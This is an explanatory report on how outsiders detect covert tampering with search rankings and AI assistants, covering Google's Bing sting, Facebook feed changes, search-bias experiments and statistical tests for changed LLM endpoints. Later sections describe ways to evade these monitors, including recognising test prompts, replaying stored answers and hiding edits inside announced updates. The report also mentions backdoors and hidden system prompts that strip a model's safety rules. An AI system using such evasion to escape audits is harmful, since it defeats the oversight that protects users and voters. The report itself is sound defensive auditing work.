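Google wrote temporary code that let it put any page it chose at the top of its own results for about 100 nonsense queries, which Google's Amit Singhal compared to "marked bills in a bank". Before the test, neither Google nor Bing had any matches for these queries, apart from a few poor ones, according to Search Engine Land's original report. For "hiybbprqag", for example, Google planted a theatre seating chart. Twenty engineers then installed Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar, searched Google for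 the nonsense words and clicked on the planted pages. Within weeks, Bing was returning the planted page for seven to nine of the queries, according to NDTV.

The test had almost no risk of a false alarm, even though fewer than 10% of the queries produced a match. Nothing on the web connects "hiybbprqag" with a seating chart. Even if each query had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental match, the probability of seven or more matches would be far below one in a trillion. Most of the queries failed, however, and eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results* notes that Google couldn't explain why. Copying on a smaller scale could therefore have produced no matches at all, so a negative result would have been much weaker evidence.

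Microsoft replied that Bing learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share their data, and that this was one of more than 1,000 signals in its formula. The test can't show whether Bing singled out Google or learned from clicks on any website. Google could have investigated this by having the same engineers enter nonsense words in the search boxes of a few unrelated sites and click on those results too. The two companies quarreled publicly, but the dispute ended without a penalty.

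Canary questions borrow from this idea. Auditors ask the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in the answers that could be signs of tampering. False alarms are more likely with this method, because an assistant's answer about a real candidate can change for many innocent reasons.

### Changes to feeds at Facebook and X

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the Facebook news feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. As far as is known, Meta was not trying to favour a candidate. But the case is a useful test of outside detection because the changes were substantial and, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of them.

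Guess and colleagues were running an academic experiment on Facebook at the time. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they compared users given a reverse chronological feed with users who kept the normal algorithm. They reported in Science in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. They did not mention the 63 changes, which had altered that feed partway through the experiment.

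According to Courthouse News, Bagchi and colleagues became suspicious when they noticed that the dates overlapped. They knew about the changes from press coverage and a congressional investigation. They used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of articles from more than 1,000 news outlets, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets had fallen by about 24% after the election.

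Undoing that drop would shrink the reported gap from 41% to about 22% if the drop had applied throughout the experiment. The right adjustment is uncertain and may well be smaller, because the period after the election made up only 51 of the experiment's 91 days and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers, and an editor at Science said no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

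The reanalysis took nearly four years to appear, and it depended on Meta. Outsiders knew when to look because information about the changes had already come out, and they could measure the effect because Meta had shared the data. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to look for similar changes around the 2024 election.

For that election, researchers studying X had only public engagement figures. Graham and Andrejevic looked for a structural break, a date on which a series of numbers jumps to a new level, and found one in mid-July 2024. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%. Graham says these increases were far larger than those of other prominent political accounts. In a second comparison, Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democrat-leaning ones.

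The method uses the other accounts to estimate what would have happened to Musk's if the algorithm hadn't changed. That works only if nothing else affected Musk differently. But the break coincides with 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* notes that engagement with all the political accounts in the study rose after that date. Musk was famous and had just taken sides, so he would have attracted more attention than the others under any algorithm.

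Likes and retweets also measure what users did after seeing a post. To tell whether X changed its algorithm, an investigator needs to know how often X showed Musk's posts to people who hadn't asked for them, before and after that day. Tech Policy Press called the findings preliminary, and they remain suggestive, because either an edit to the algorithm or the news could have produced this pattern.

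### How many people notice a biased ranking

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments that measured the effect of a biased ranking and the share of people who noticed the bias. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results. Every group could open the same pages, but in a different order. One group saw pages favourable to the first candidate at the top, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw a balanced order. Afterwards they voted again. The first four experiments tested Americans on an old Australian election that few of them knew anything about. The fifth tested undecided Indian voters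 during India's 2014 election, with a separate group for each of the three main candidates.

The main measure was the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the candidate their ranking favoured. In the fourth experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people with a biased ranking chose that candidate before searching and 961 did afterwards, an increase of 37.1%. The share choosing that candidate rose from 50% to 69%, or about 19 percentage points. The table gives both figures because the difference between them matters most for the Indian voters.

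| Experiment | Participants | Increase in supporters | Increase in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, San Diego | 102 | 48.4% | 22 | 25% |
| 2, San Diego | 102 | 63.3% | 28 | 15% |
| 3, San Diego | 102 | 36.7% | 16 | 0% |
| 4, US, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 | 8.6% |
| 5, India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

The effect on voters in a real campaign was 3.6 points, much smaller than the often-quoted "20% or more". A shift of that size could still decide a close election if it lasted, but Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that it might fade within hours.

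The bias was easy to hide. In the second experiment, the researchers swapped the result in fourth place with one that favoured the other candidate, and in the third experiment they did the same with the result in third place. These changes reduced the share of participants who noticed the bias from a quarter to zero. The larger online sample saw the same swap as the third experiment, and 8.6% noticed the bias, perhaps because these people used the internet more.

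These shares are probably too low. The researchers didn't want to suggest the bias to participants, so they asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, then searched the comments for signs that they had recognised the bias. Anyone who noticed it but wasn't bothered would have counted as unaware. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports later experiments on topics other than elections. When results about artificial intelligence were biased without disguise, 38.2% of participants noticed, but the number choosing the favoured view still rose by 25%.

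Even if only 0.5% of people noticed the bias, that would be 5,000 in a million, but each of them would have only an impression that the results were one-sided. Noticing the bias also didn't protect people from it. In the fourth experiment, the number of supporters rose by 45% among those who noticed and 36% among those who didn't, though only 120 people had noticed, so the difference could be chance.

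### Monitoring real searches and choosing a neutral standard

Epstein then looked for bias in Google itself. In 2016 his team recorded the election searches of 95 people, 21 of them undecided, over the 25 days before the vote, and paid online workers to judge whether each set of results was biased. He concluded that the results favoured Hillary Clinton and might have shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes. His later projects were much larger, covering 47,300 searches in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). By December 2023 he reported a panel of more than 13,000 registered voters across all 50 states.

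Recording what real people see is a sensible design, because a company can show different results to different users, but Epstein's conclusions from the recordings are questionable. *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), a PolitiFact fact-check, collected the objections. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School said that the researchers had never defined bias and had simply asked strangers whether a page looked biased. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, said that the paper gave too little information to show how the sample led to an estimate of millions of votes.

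The treatment of Gmail users is more damaging. The researchers discarded these users' results because they showed less bias, suggesting that Google might have identified the users and sent them unbiased results. Google could in principle do that, but by this reasoning no result could count in Google's favour, because biased results would be taken as evidence of manipulation and unbiased results as evidence of concealment.

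Epstein's account of Google's role has also varied. He told PolitiFact in 2019 that he had never said Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election, but told the Senate in 2023 that Google had "shifted more than 2.6 million votes" using "subliminal techniques". Google says it has never altered search results to manipulate political sentiment, and its chief executive told Congress that the company had examined Epstein's findings and judged the method flawed.

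*Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) reports that earlier audits of search engines in normal use found little evidence of partisan bias. One of those audits found that people with opposing politics typed different queries but got very similar results.

A more recent study used a more careful standard of comparison and did find a skew. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues sent automated browsers to four search engines before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections and counted how often parties and politicians appeared in the results. They compared Google's counts with past election results, opinion polls and news coverage. In Europe, far-right names appeared more often than any of these would predict.

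The apparent slant of the US results depends heavily on the standard used to judge it. Of the issues that appeared in Google's results, 83% mattered more to Republican voters, but the figure fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy, which voters of both parties care about. Many of the far-right names in Google's European results appeared in news links, some of which were presumably critical, so a mention isn't necessarily an endorsement. The study is good evidence that the results were uneven, but it can't show whether anyone at Google intended that.

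### Rivals, researchers and compelled records

| Case | Who noticed first | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Rival airlines | The screens and Crandall's admission | 8 years to the rules |
| Google Shopping | Foundem, a rival | Google's documents and search records | 11 years to the fine, 18 to the final judgment |
| Naver | Competition authority | Record of ranking changes | 8 years from the first known change |
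| Coupang | Competition authority | Investigation at the company | 5 years |
| Bing | Google, a rival | Planted queries | About half a year |
| Facebook feed | Press and Congress, then researchers | Data from Meta | Nearly 4 years |
| Musk's account on X | Researchers | Still unresolved | Under 4 months to publication |

Rivals noticed early because they already tracked what they were losing, such as bookings or visitors. They were also biased, and companies sometimes blame competitors for their own failures. In the Google Shopping case, the regulator obtained proof of what a rival had suspected.

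Outside investigators worked faster than any competition authority, but they established a cause only where they controlled part of the experiment, as Google did, or where the company had revealed what it changed. On X, neither condition held, and the researchers could show a jump and little more. The authorities got further because they could demand records, but their quickest case took five years. An election campaign is over in months, so the prospect of such a case does little to deter someone trying to win one.

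Companies keep a lot of data, and a regulator that asks in time can often get it. The 1.7 billion queries in the Google case are evidence against Epstein and Li's argument that search results leave no trail for the authorities because nobody stores them.

### Why an answer engine is harder to catch

People can easily see and agree on a result's position in a ranked list. If a newspaper that has investigated Marsh falls from first place to fortieth, a single search shows the drop. Someone testing whether an assistant favours Marsh over Dunne has no position to record and must first decide how to score the emphasis and caveats in its answers.

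Damião and colleagues encountered this when they extended their audit to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They could still count names, but they had only 205 answers from the two assistants, compared with about 4,360 pages of search results. The assistants sometimes refused to answer, and the patterns varied with the model, the language and the wording of the question. Counting names would also miss the subtle pro-Marsh edit, because the edited assistant names both candidates every time.

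A rival also loses its easiest check when answers vary. Foundem could type the same query every morning and note where it ranked, but Dunne's campaign would get a differently worded comparison each time and would need a large sample from before and after the edit to detect a small shift. The assistant's owner could also use Coupang's defence, since a company can always say that its wording was a matter of presentation.

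The most important thing missing here may be an injured party who notices the harm. Dunne is harmed when a voter reads a tilted comparison and moves towards Marsh, but the campaign sees no cancelled booking or missing visitor. Its polls wouldn't distinguish that voter from those who moved for other reasons.

Tampering with retrieval is an exception, because the websites that an assistant cites can count the visitors it sends them. Suppose a newspaper normally gets 10,000 visitors a day from an assistant, and 5% of them come from answers about the election. If someone removed the newspaper from those answers, it would lose 3,500 of the 70,000 visitors it expected over a week. Chance alone would typically move the weekly total by about 265 (the square root of 70,000). News events would move it by more, but the paper could compare its election pages with its sports pages, or exchange figures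 with other newspapers. If only the papers that had investigated Marsh had lost visitors, they would have a complaint as concrete as Foundem's. An edit to the system prompt or the weights might leave every citation in place, in which case newspapers would have no lost visitors to report.

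## Testing whether the system has changed at all

An outsider who can't count lost visitors can still test whether an assistant is the same system it was last week. This is easier than measuring which way its answers lean. An auditor needs about 1,560 answers a month to detect a five-point shift towards Marsh by counting them. If she only wants to know whether the system has changed, she can use prompts on any subject and choose those whose answers are most sensitive to changes. One recent method needs only 15 one-word replies per test.

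Such a test, run with web search turned off, might have settled whether xAI had altered Grok in April 2025, when the chatbot stopped naming Musk and Trump as spreaders of disinformation.

Most of this research began as consumer protection for developers, who rent models through APIs, often from resellers. A reseller can save money by quietly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The tests therefore examine endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one company through its API. Some of the tests are much better at catching a substituted model than at finding a pro-Marsh edit.

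### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next word a score. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a piece of a word.) Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. If word $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, controls how often the model departs from its first choice. As $T$ approaches zero, the highest-scoring word takes nearly all the probability.

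Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Servers process many people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next word kept fluctuating around a steady average.

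A different answer therefore proves nothing by itself, and the auditor has to compare many answers from before and after.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a standard procedure that needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or, more usefully for closed models, the same API at an earlier date.

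Their best test measures how alike two answers are by lining them up and counting the positions where the characters agree. Write $k(a,b)$ for that similarity, with answers $a$ and $a'$ from March and $b$ and $b'$ from May. The distance between the two months is

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs. Suppose that two March answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two May answers. If a March answer and a May answer also agree at 30%, the distance is zero. If they agree at only 25%, it is 0.10.

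To judge whether 0.10 is large, the auditor shuffles the March and May labels at random and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, she reports a change. If the system has not changed, she will still report a change about one time in twenty.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt. Each prompt asked a model to continue a short Wikipedia excerpt. The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that they had compressed or watermarked. They then audited 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published.

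In another experiment, more relevant to tampering, they retrained a Llama model on programming examples and then tested it with the Wikipedia prompts. The test caught the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Retraining a model to favour Marsh would probably leave similar traces in its answers about chemistry or film, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess which topic was targeted. The same should hold for a backdoor, whose trigger she has no hope of guessing, as long as her baseline predates the training that planted it.

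### Using a trusted copy of the model

If the weights are public, the auditor can run a genuine copy and send far fewer queries to the suspect API. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 questions once to the API and 100 times to the local copy. They score every answer by how high its words rank in the local copy's list of likely next words. Then, for each question, they find where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores.

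If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between the least and the most surprising, so the positions should spread out evenly across 100 questions. The copy will tend to assign lower probability to an altered model's answers, and their positions will bunch towards the most surprising end. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's outputs, notes as a drawback that the auditor needs word probabilities from the reference model, whereas Model Equality Testing needs only samples of text.

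The test did well against hidden system prompts. Zhu and colleagues secretly added instructions that tell a model to abandon its safety rules, varied the share of requests that received them from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 in all six combinations of model and prompt. But such instructions change the tone of almost every answer. An instruction to open every comparison of candidates with Marsh's record would barely affect an answer about cooking, so it would be much harder to catch with general questions. The test also mostly missed models that the researchers had compressed to eight-bit numbers, which changes the weights only slightly.

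The method's questions come from real conversations, so a company would struggle to recognise them as a test. But the method can't audit ChatGPT or Gemini, because nobody outside OpenAI or Google has a copy of the models behind them.

### Tracking the model's word probabilities

Some APIs return each word along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates for that position, usually as logarithms. An auditor can learn much more from these probabilities than from the word alone, just as you learn more from being told a coin's bias than from seeing one toss.

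Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log-probabilities, which the APIs supply for between 5 and 20 candidates. If candidate $i$ has an average log-probability of $\bar a_i$ in the baseline and $\bar b_i$ in the new sample, the distance over $n$ candidates is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

and they shuffle the labels to judge its size, as before. Sampling once an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for Model Equality Testing. The method could often detect a single step of retraining on a single conversation.

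The test did much worse when the retraining used LoRA, a technique that takes little compute and confines the change to a small part of the model's possible adjustments. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small test model only about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step. This gap matters because LoRA is an obvious choice for someone making a quick and discreet edit.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. One was in xAI's Grok 4, and none was in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

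The method works only if a company reveals log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. A company can also make the test more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

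*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model using moderately obscure facts, on which the model keeps giving the same answer while others give different ones. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably put the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 126 °C. A wrong answer works just as well if the model repeats it. Better-known facts, such as the boiling point of water, don't distinguish models because most of them agree, and if a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different guess every time.

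The auditor collects a few hundred such questions from the official API and asks them again to see how often the model's answers change. GPT-5.4's answers changed on 1.6% of 317 questions. Because that measurement could be low by chance, the method uses an upper estimate of the true rate, here about 4%, and flags the suspect endpoint only if its answers differ significantly more often than that. For GPT-5.4, that would take about 20 differing answers.

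Fang and colleagues tested 16 models and caught all 155 substitutions that could plausibly save a reseller money, with no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged endpoints. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the work of finding the questions. When the researchers retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, ten still matched their fingerprints. The eleventh, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.AI, gave answers that differed from its old ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

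The method is designed to raise no alarm when a reseller adds its own system prompt or retrieval, because an honest reseller may do so. This is its main strength, but it is a serious weakness for an investigator of covert tampering. The researchers chose questions whose answers survive such changes, then tested five models in six set-ups each, with role prompts such as customer support or medical triage and, in some cases, extra retrieved text. The test raised no alarm in any of the 30 trials. It would presumably also miss a prompt that favours Marsh.

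Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 29 of the same 30 trials. Fang and colleagues count these alarms as errors, but someone looking for a secret change to a system prompt would want most of them. Some of the alarms came from changes in temperature, which the set-ups also varied, since four of the five models triggered the test even without a role prompt.

A newer test, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), falls between these extremes. It asks an endpoint to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to favour certain options, which differ from model to model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For some models, changing only the endpoint's settings triggered the test, though this varied a lot with the model and the setting.

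### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that comes close to the sensitivity of log-probability tracking using only the model's text output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two or more next words.

Suppose that two words are far ahead of all others, and that the first leads the second by a gap of $g$ in score. The formula for temperature then simplifies to

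$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first word. Say the two words are tied, so $g$ is zero, and a small alteration to the model raises it to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first word's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, and the auditor would need about 630,000 answers in each sample to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%. A handful of answers would show that the model has stopped choosing the second word.

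The tie is essential. If the first word had led by 2, the model would have chosen it practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the alteration. For two words, the evidence that each answer carries about a small change $\Delta g$ in the gap is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(\Delta g)^2}{T^2}$$

As the temperature $T$ falls, $T^2$ shrinks. If two words are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit. Otherwise, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the evidence vanishes. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for any number of tied words and almost any small alteration of the weights.

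Computers store scores with limited precision, so two slightly different scores can round to the same number and tie exactly, which would almost never happen if scores could take any value. Random variation in the servers' arithmetic can also change which of two nearly tied scores comes out higher.

#### Finding the prompts

An auditor can find border inputs without knowing anything about the model. The auditor sends many random one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature available, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one reply. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three tries will match a quarter of the time and the auditor will miss it, but there are usually plenty of other candidates. On most of the commercial APIs tested, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline.

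The researchers tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints, covering 78 models, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints, including some where they had to pay for extra reasoning tokens. They left out expensive endpoints, and so probably most of the models behind the leading assistants. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the auditor has to search separately for each model she wants to monitor.

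#### The comparison rule and its errors

The simplest rule is to raise the alarm if a word appears in the baseline but not in the new sample, or the other way round. Suppose that $k$ words are tied and equally likely, and that the auditor has $n_1$ baseline answers and $n_2$ new ones. If nothing has changed, a false alarm requires one of the samples to have missed a word. Any given word is absent from all $n$ answers in a sample with probability $(1-1/k)^n$, and there are $k$ words that could be absent, so the chance of missing at least one is no more than

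$$m(n) = k\,(1-1/k)^n$$

Chauvin and colleagues add the two samples together, which limits the probability of a false alarm to $m(n_1) + m(n_2)$.

With two tied words, 50 baseline answers and three new ones, the first term is negligible and the second is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%, the same as the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. The rule is much better at avoiding misses. If an alteration makes the model always choose one of the two words, the rule misses the change only if all 50 baseline answers were that same word, a chance of about one in a quadrillion.

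The auditor could reduce false alarms to 0.2% by collecting ten new answers instead of three. But the researchers got better results for the same money by spreading the requests over several prompts, and they settled on five prompts with three new answers each. The simple rule would be useless with five prompts, because at least one of them would give a false alarm 76% of the time. So the researchers replaced it with a graded measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each word's share, and averaged it over the prompts.

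If the baseline is an even split between two words, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. An unchanged model will average 0.25. A model that has settled on one of the two words will score 0.5 on every prompt, and one that has switched to entirely new words will score 1. If the auditor flags a change only when all five prompts reach 0.5, she will wrongly flag an unchanged model in about 0.1% of tests. If she requires only four of the five to reach 0.5, that rises to about 1.6%.

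Even a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces about nine false alarms a year if a tester checks every hour, so the tester should wait to see whether a change lasts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this problem by adding up evidence from successive tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold. It sends 800 short requests every few hours. In trials, it detected a different model, a new version and a compressed copy at the next test, but it needed 18 tests to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

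#### Results

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models of up to nine billion parameters, which they altered by retraining them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They report accuracy as ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model produces a higher score than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one. This measure doesn't depend on where the auditor sets her threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

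B3IT scored 0.9 with hourly tests costing about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of Model Equality Testing adapted to zero temperature scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. B3IT scored 0.87 on a model retrained for a single step. The paper lists edited system prompts among the changes a monitor might meet, but its benchmark didn't include any. Added text changes the model's scores for the words that follow, so B3IT would probably react to a new prompt that applied to every request, but how reliably is unknown.

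They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, collecting three new answers to each prompt every day. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this standard. One change matched a public changelog entry about the hosting company Together AI redirecting requests for one of Mistral's models to an entirely different model on 29 January 2026. Two more may be related to another entry in the same changelog, although the endpoints belonged to other companies. The remaining five have no public explanation.

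### What an alarm does and doesn't tell an investigator

| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, plus earlier answers or a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit | Very small changes |
| Rank-based test | Text, plus a copy of the model to run | 100 API requests per audit, plus computing | Light compression; it can't test closed models |
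| Log-probability tracking | Word probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year | Light retraining with LoRA |
| KBF | Text, plus reference answers | Up to $0.67 per audit | Changes to the system prompt or retrieval |
| B3IT | Text at very low temperature | $2.20 a year | Models that hide their reasoning |

Even harmless changes can set off the more sensitive tests. In December 2025, the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues flagged a model served by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. Another company's endpoint was so unstable that nearly every test reported a change. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing always flagged one endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

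The 2025 monitoring of log-probabilities found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and nobody has shown that any of them was tampering. If one such change in 100 were an attempt to help Marsh, the other 99 alarms would have innocent causes. An alarm gives the auditor a date, sometimes accurate to the hour. She can compare it with the company's announcements and with political events, and start asking the engine political questions to see which way its answers have moved. A regulator could use the date to demand that day's edit logs.

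Several of the tests also need a reference the auditor can trust. A developer who suspects a reseller can compare its outputs with those of the model's official API. An investigator who suspects OpenAI or Google can't do that, because the official API may be running the altered model too. She can only compare the system's outputs with its earlier ones, which won't reveal tampering that predates her baseline.

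The larger problem is that these tests mostly reach the API, while the public uses the app. Consumer apps generally don't let users set the temperature or see word probabilities, and the app may have a different system prompt. Someone monitoring only the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses would probably have seen no change the morning Grok began talking about "white genocide" on X. Fang and colleagues' questions did work through three programming assistants without control over temperature, but their test ignores system prompts, so it would probably miss a change made there.

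A test that doesn't trigger a search can't detect an edit to retrieval. If the software sends only questions about Marsh and Dunne to an altered model, a prompt consisting of the letter "x" will never reach it. Tampering is also hard to detect if only a small random share of requests goes to the altered model. Even with two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues could detect a substitute model 95% of the time only if it handled at least 15% of requests, or 55% for some pairs of models. By comparison, Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests.

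A company that knows about the tests could try to recognise them, since the researchers have published their code and a stream of one-letter prompts at zero temperature looks nothing like ordinary use. It could then send those prompts to an unaltered model or replay stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a reseller who wants to save a little money, but someone trying to swing an election has more to gain. Ordinary-looking questions that the auditor keeps private are a better defence, although they usually cost more.

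The simplest way to defeat a change test is to make the covert edit part of an announced update. Every test would detect a change, but people would attribute it to the update.

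## Canary questions that show which way answers have moved

An auditor can still catch an edit hidden inside an announced update if she measures which way the answers moved. An update that makes replies more cautious should affect Marsh and Dunne equally, while an edit made for Marsh will not. She needs a set of canary questions and a record of every answer, and she has to start asking before the tampering begins. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't find out afterwards how an assistant would have answered a question last week if nobody asked it then.

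### Writing the questions

Which topics to include depends on who might gain from tampering. Someone working for Marsh would care about both candidates' plans and records, the newspapers that cover them and perhaps the rules for voting. The owner of an AI company might care more about its products, its competitors and the regulators investigating it. The set should also include a few related subjects, because an edit can change answers beyond its target, as Grok's seems to have done in May 2025.

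The auditor then writes the questions in mirrored pairs, such as "What are the main criticisms of Marsh's housing plan?" and the same question about Dunne's. Suppose she rates how favourable each answer is, and the March averages are 0.4 for Marsh and 0.6 for Dunne. In May they are 0.3 and 0.2. The assistant has become harsher about both, but the gap has moved by 0.3 in Marsh's favour. The gap need not start at zero, since one candidate may have a worse record. As a control, she can add pairs about candidates in another country, because Marsh's friends have no reason to change those answers.

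Small differences in presentation also move answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had chatbots score a list of presidential actions from −5 to +5. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because the order of the list changed overnight. The auditor should therefore use the same set of varied wordings and orders in both periods. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, matched runs in this way when testing how stored facts about a user affect the sources a model cites. He also included a placebo, the fact that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, to check that an irrelevant fact had no effect.

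Some questions should have the same answer all year, such as how Marsh voted before the campaign. Others, such as which candidate is ahead, have answers that change with the news. A shift in the answers to fixed questions is much better evidence that someone changed the system, but even those answers can shift for innocent reasons. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT's US voting information now came from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. That change might have shifted the answers to questions about registration deadlines, so the auditor needs a record of announced changes.

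### Turning an answer into a number

Forced choices are the easiest answers to score. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* describes a project that asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same questions every day. In one question, an undecided Alaskan who wants to limit oil and gas development asks which candidate for governor best fits that priority. The project listed the candidates in random order and counted the picks.

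However, a forced choice may not reflect what an assistant tells people in ordinary conversation. Vasilyev cites research in which models' political positions changed once they could answer freely, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) concludes that measured political bias depends on the test used. The subtle pro-Marsh edit might never change which option the assistant picks, because it works through emphasis and caveats.

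The auditor can score open answers on a rating scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test in which 160 ChatGPT users asked election questions with the app's memory on and off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which setting had produced it. The researchers also compared pairs of answers given with memory off, to measure how much answers vary by chance. In their preliminary analysis, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, mostly through emphasis. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, so counting endorsements would have missed almost all of this shift.

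Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer. If $R$ of them lean right, $L$ lean left and $n$ is the number of sources counted, the balance is

$$B = \frac{R-L}{n}$$

so two right-leaning sources and one left-leaning source give +0.33. He gave six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models search results with equal numbers of left, centre and right publishers, plus one article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. With no facts about the user, all six leaned left, from −0.10 to −0.36. The labels came from the ratings company AllSides, so anyone who disputes its ratings will dispute the score.

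The auditor should also count refusals, because an assistant that refused questions only about Dunne would otherwise look neutral. Metaxa's project AI Watchman asks models about hundreds of topics every week. It found signs that GPT-4.1 refused questions about Israel much more often in August 2025. A month later, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say these figures can't prove a cause.

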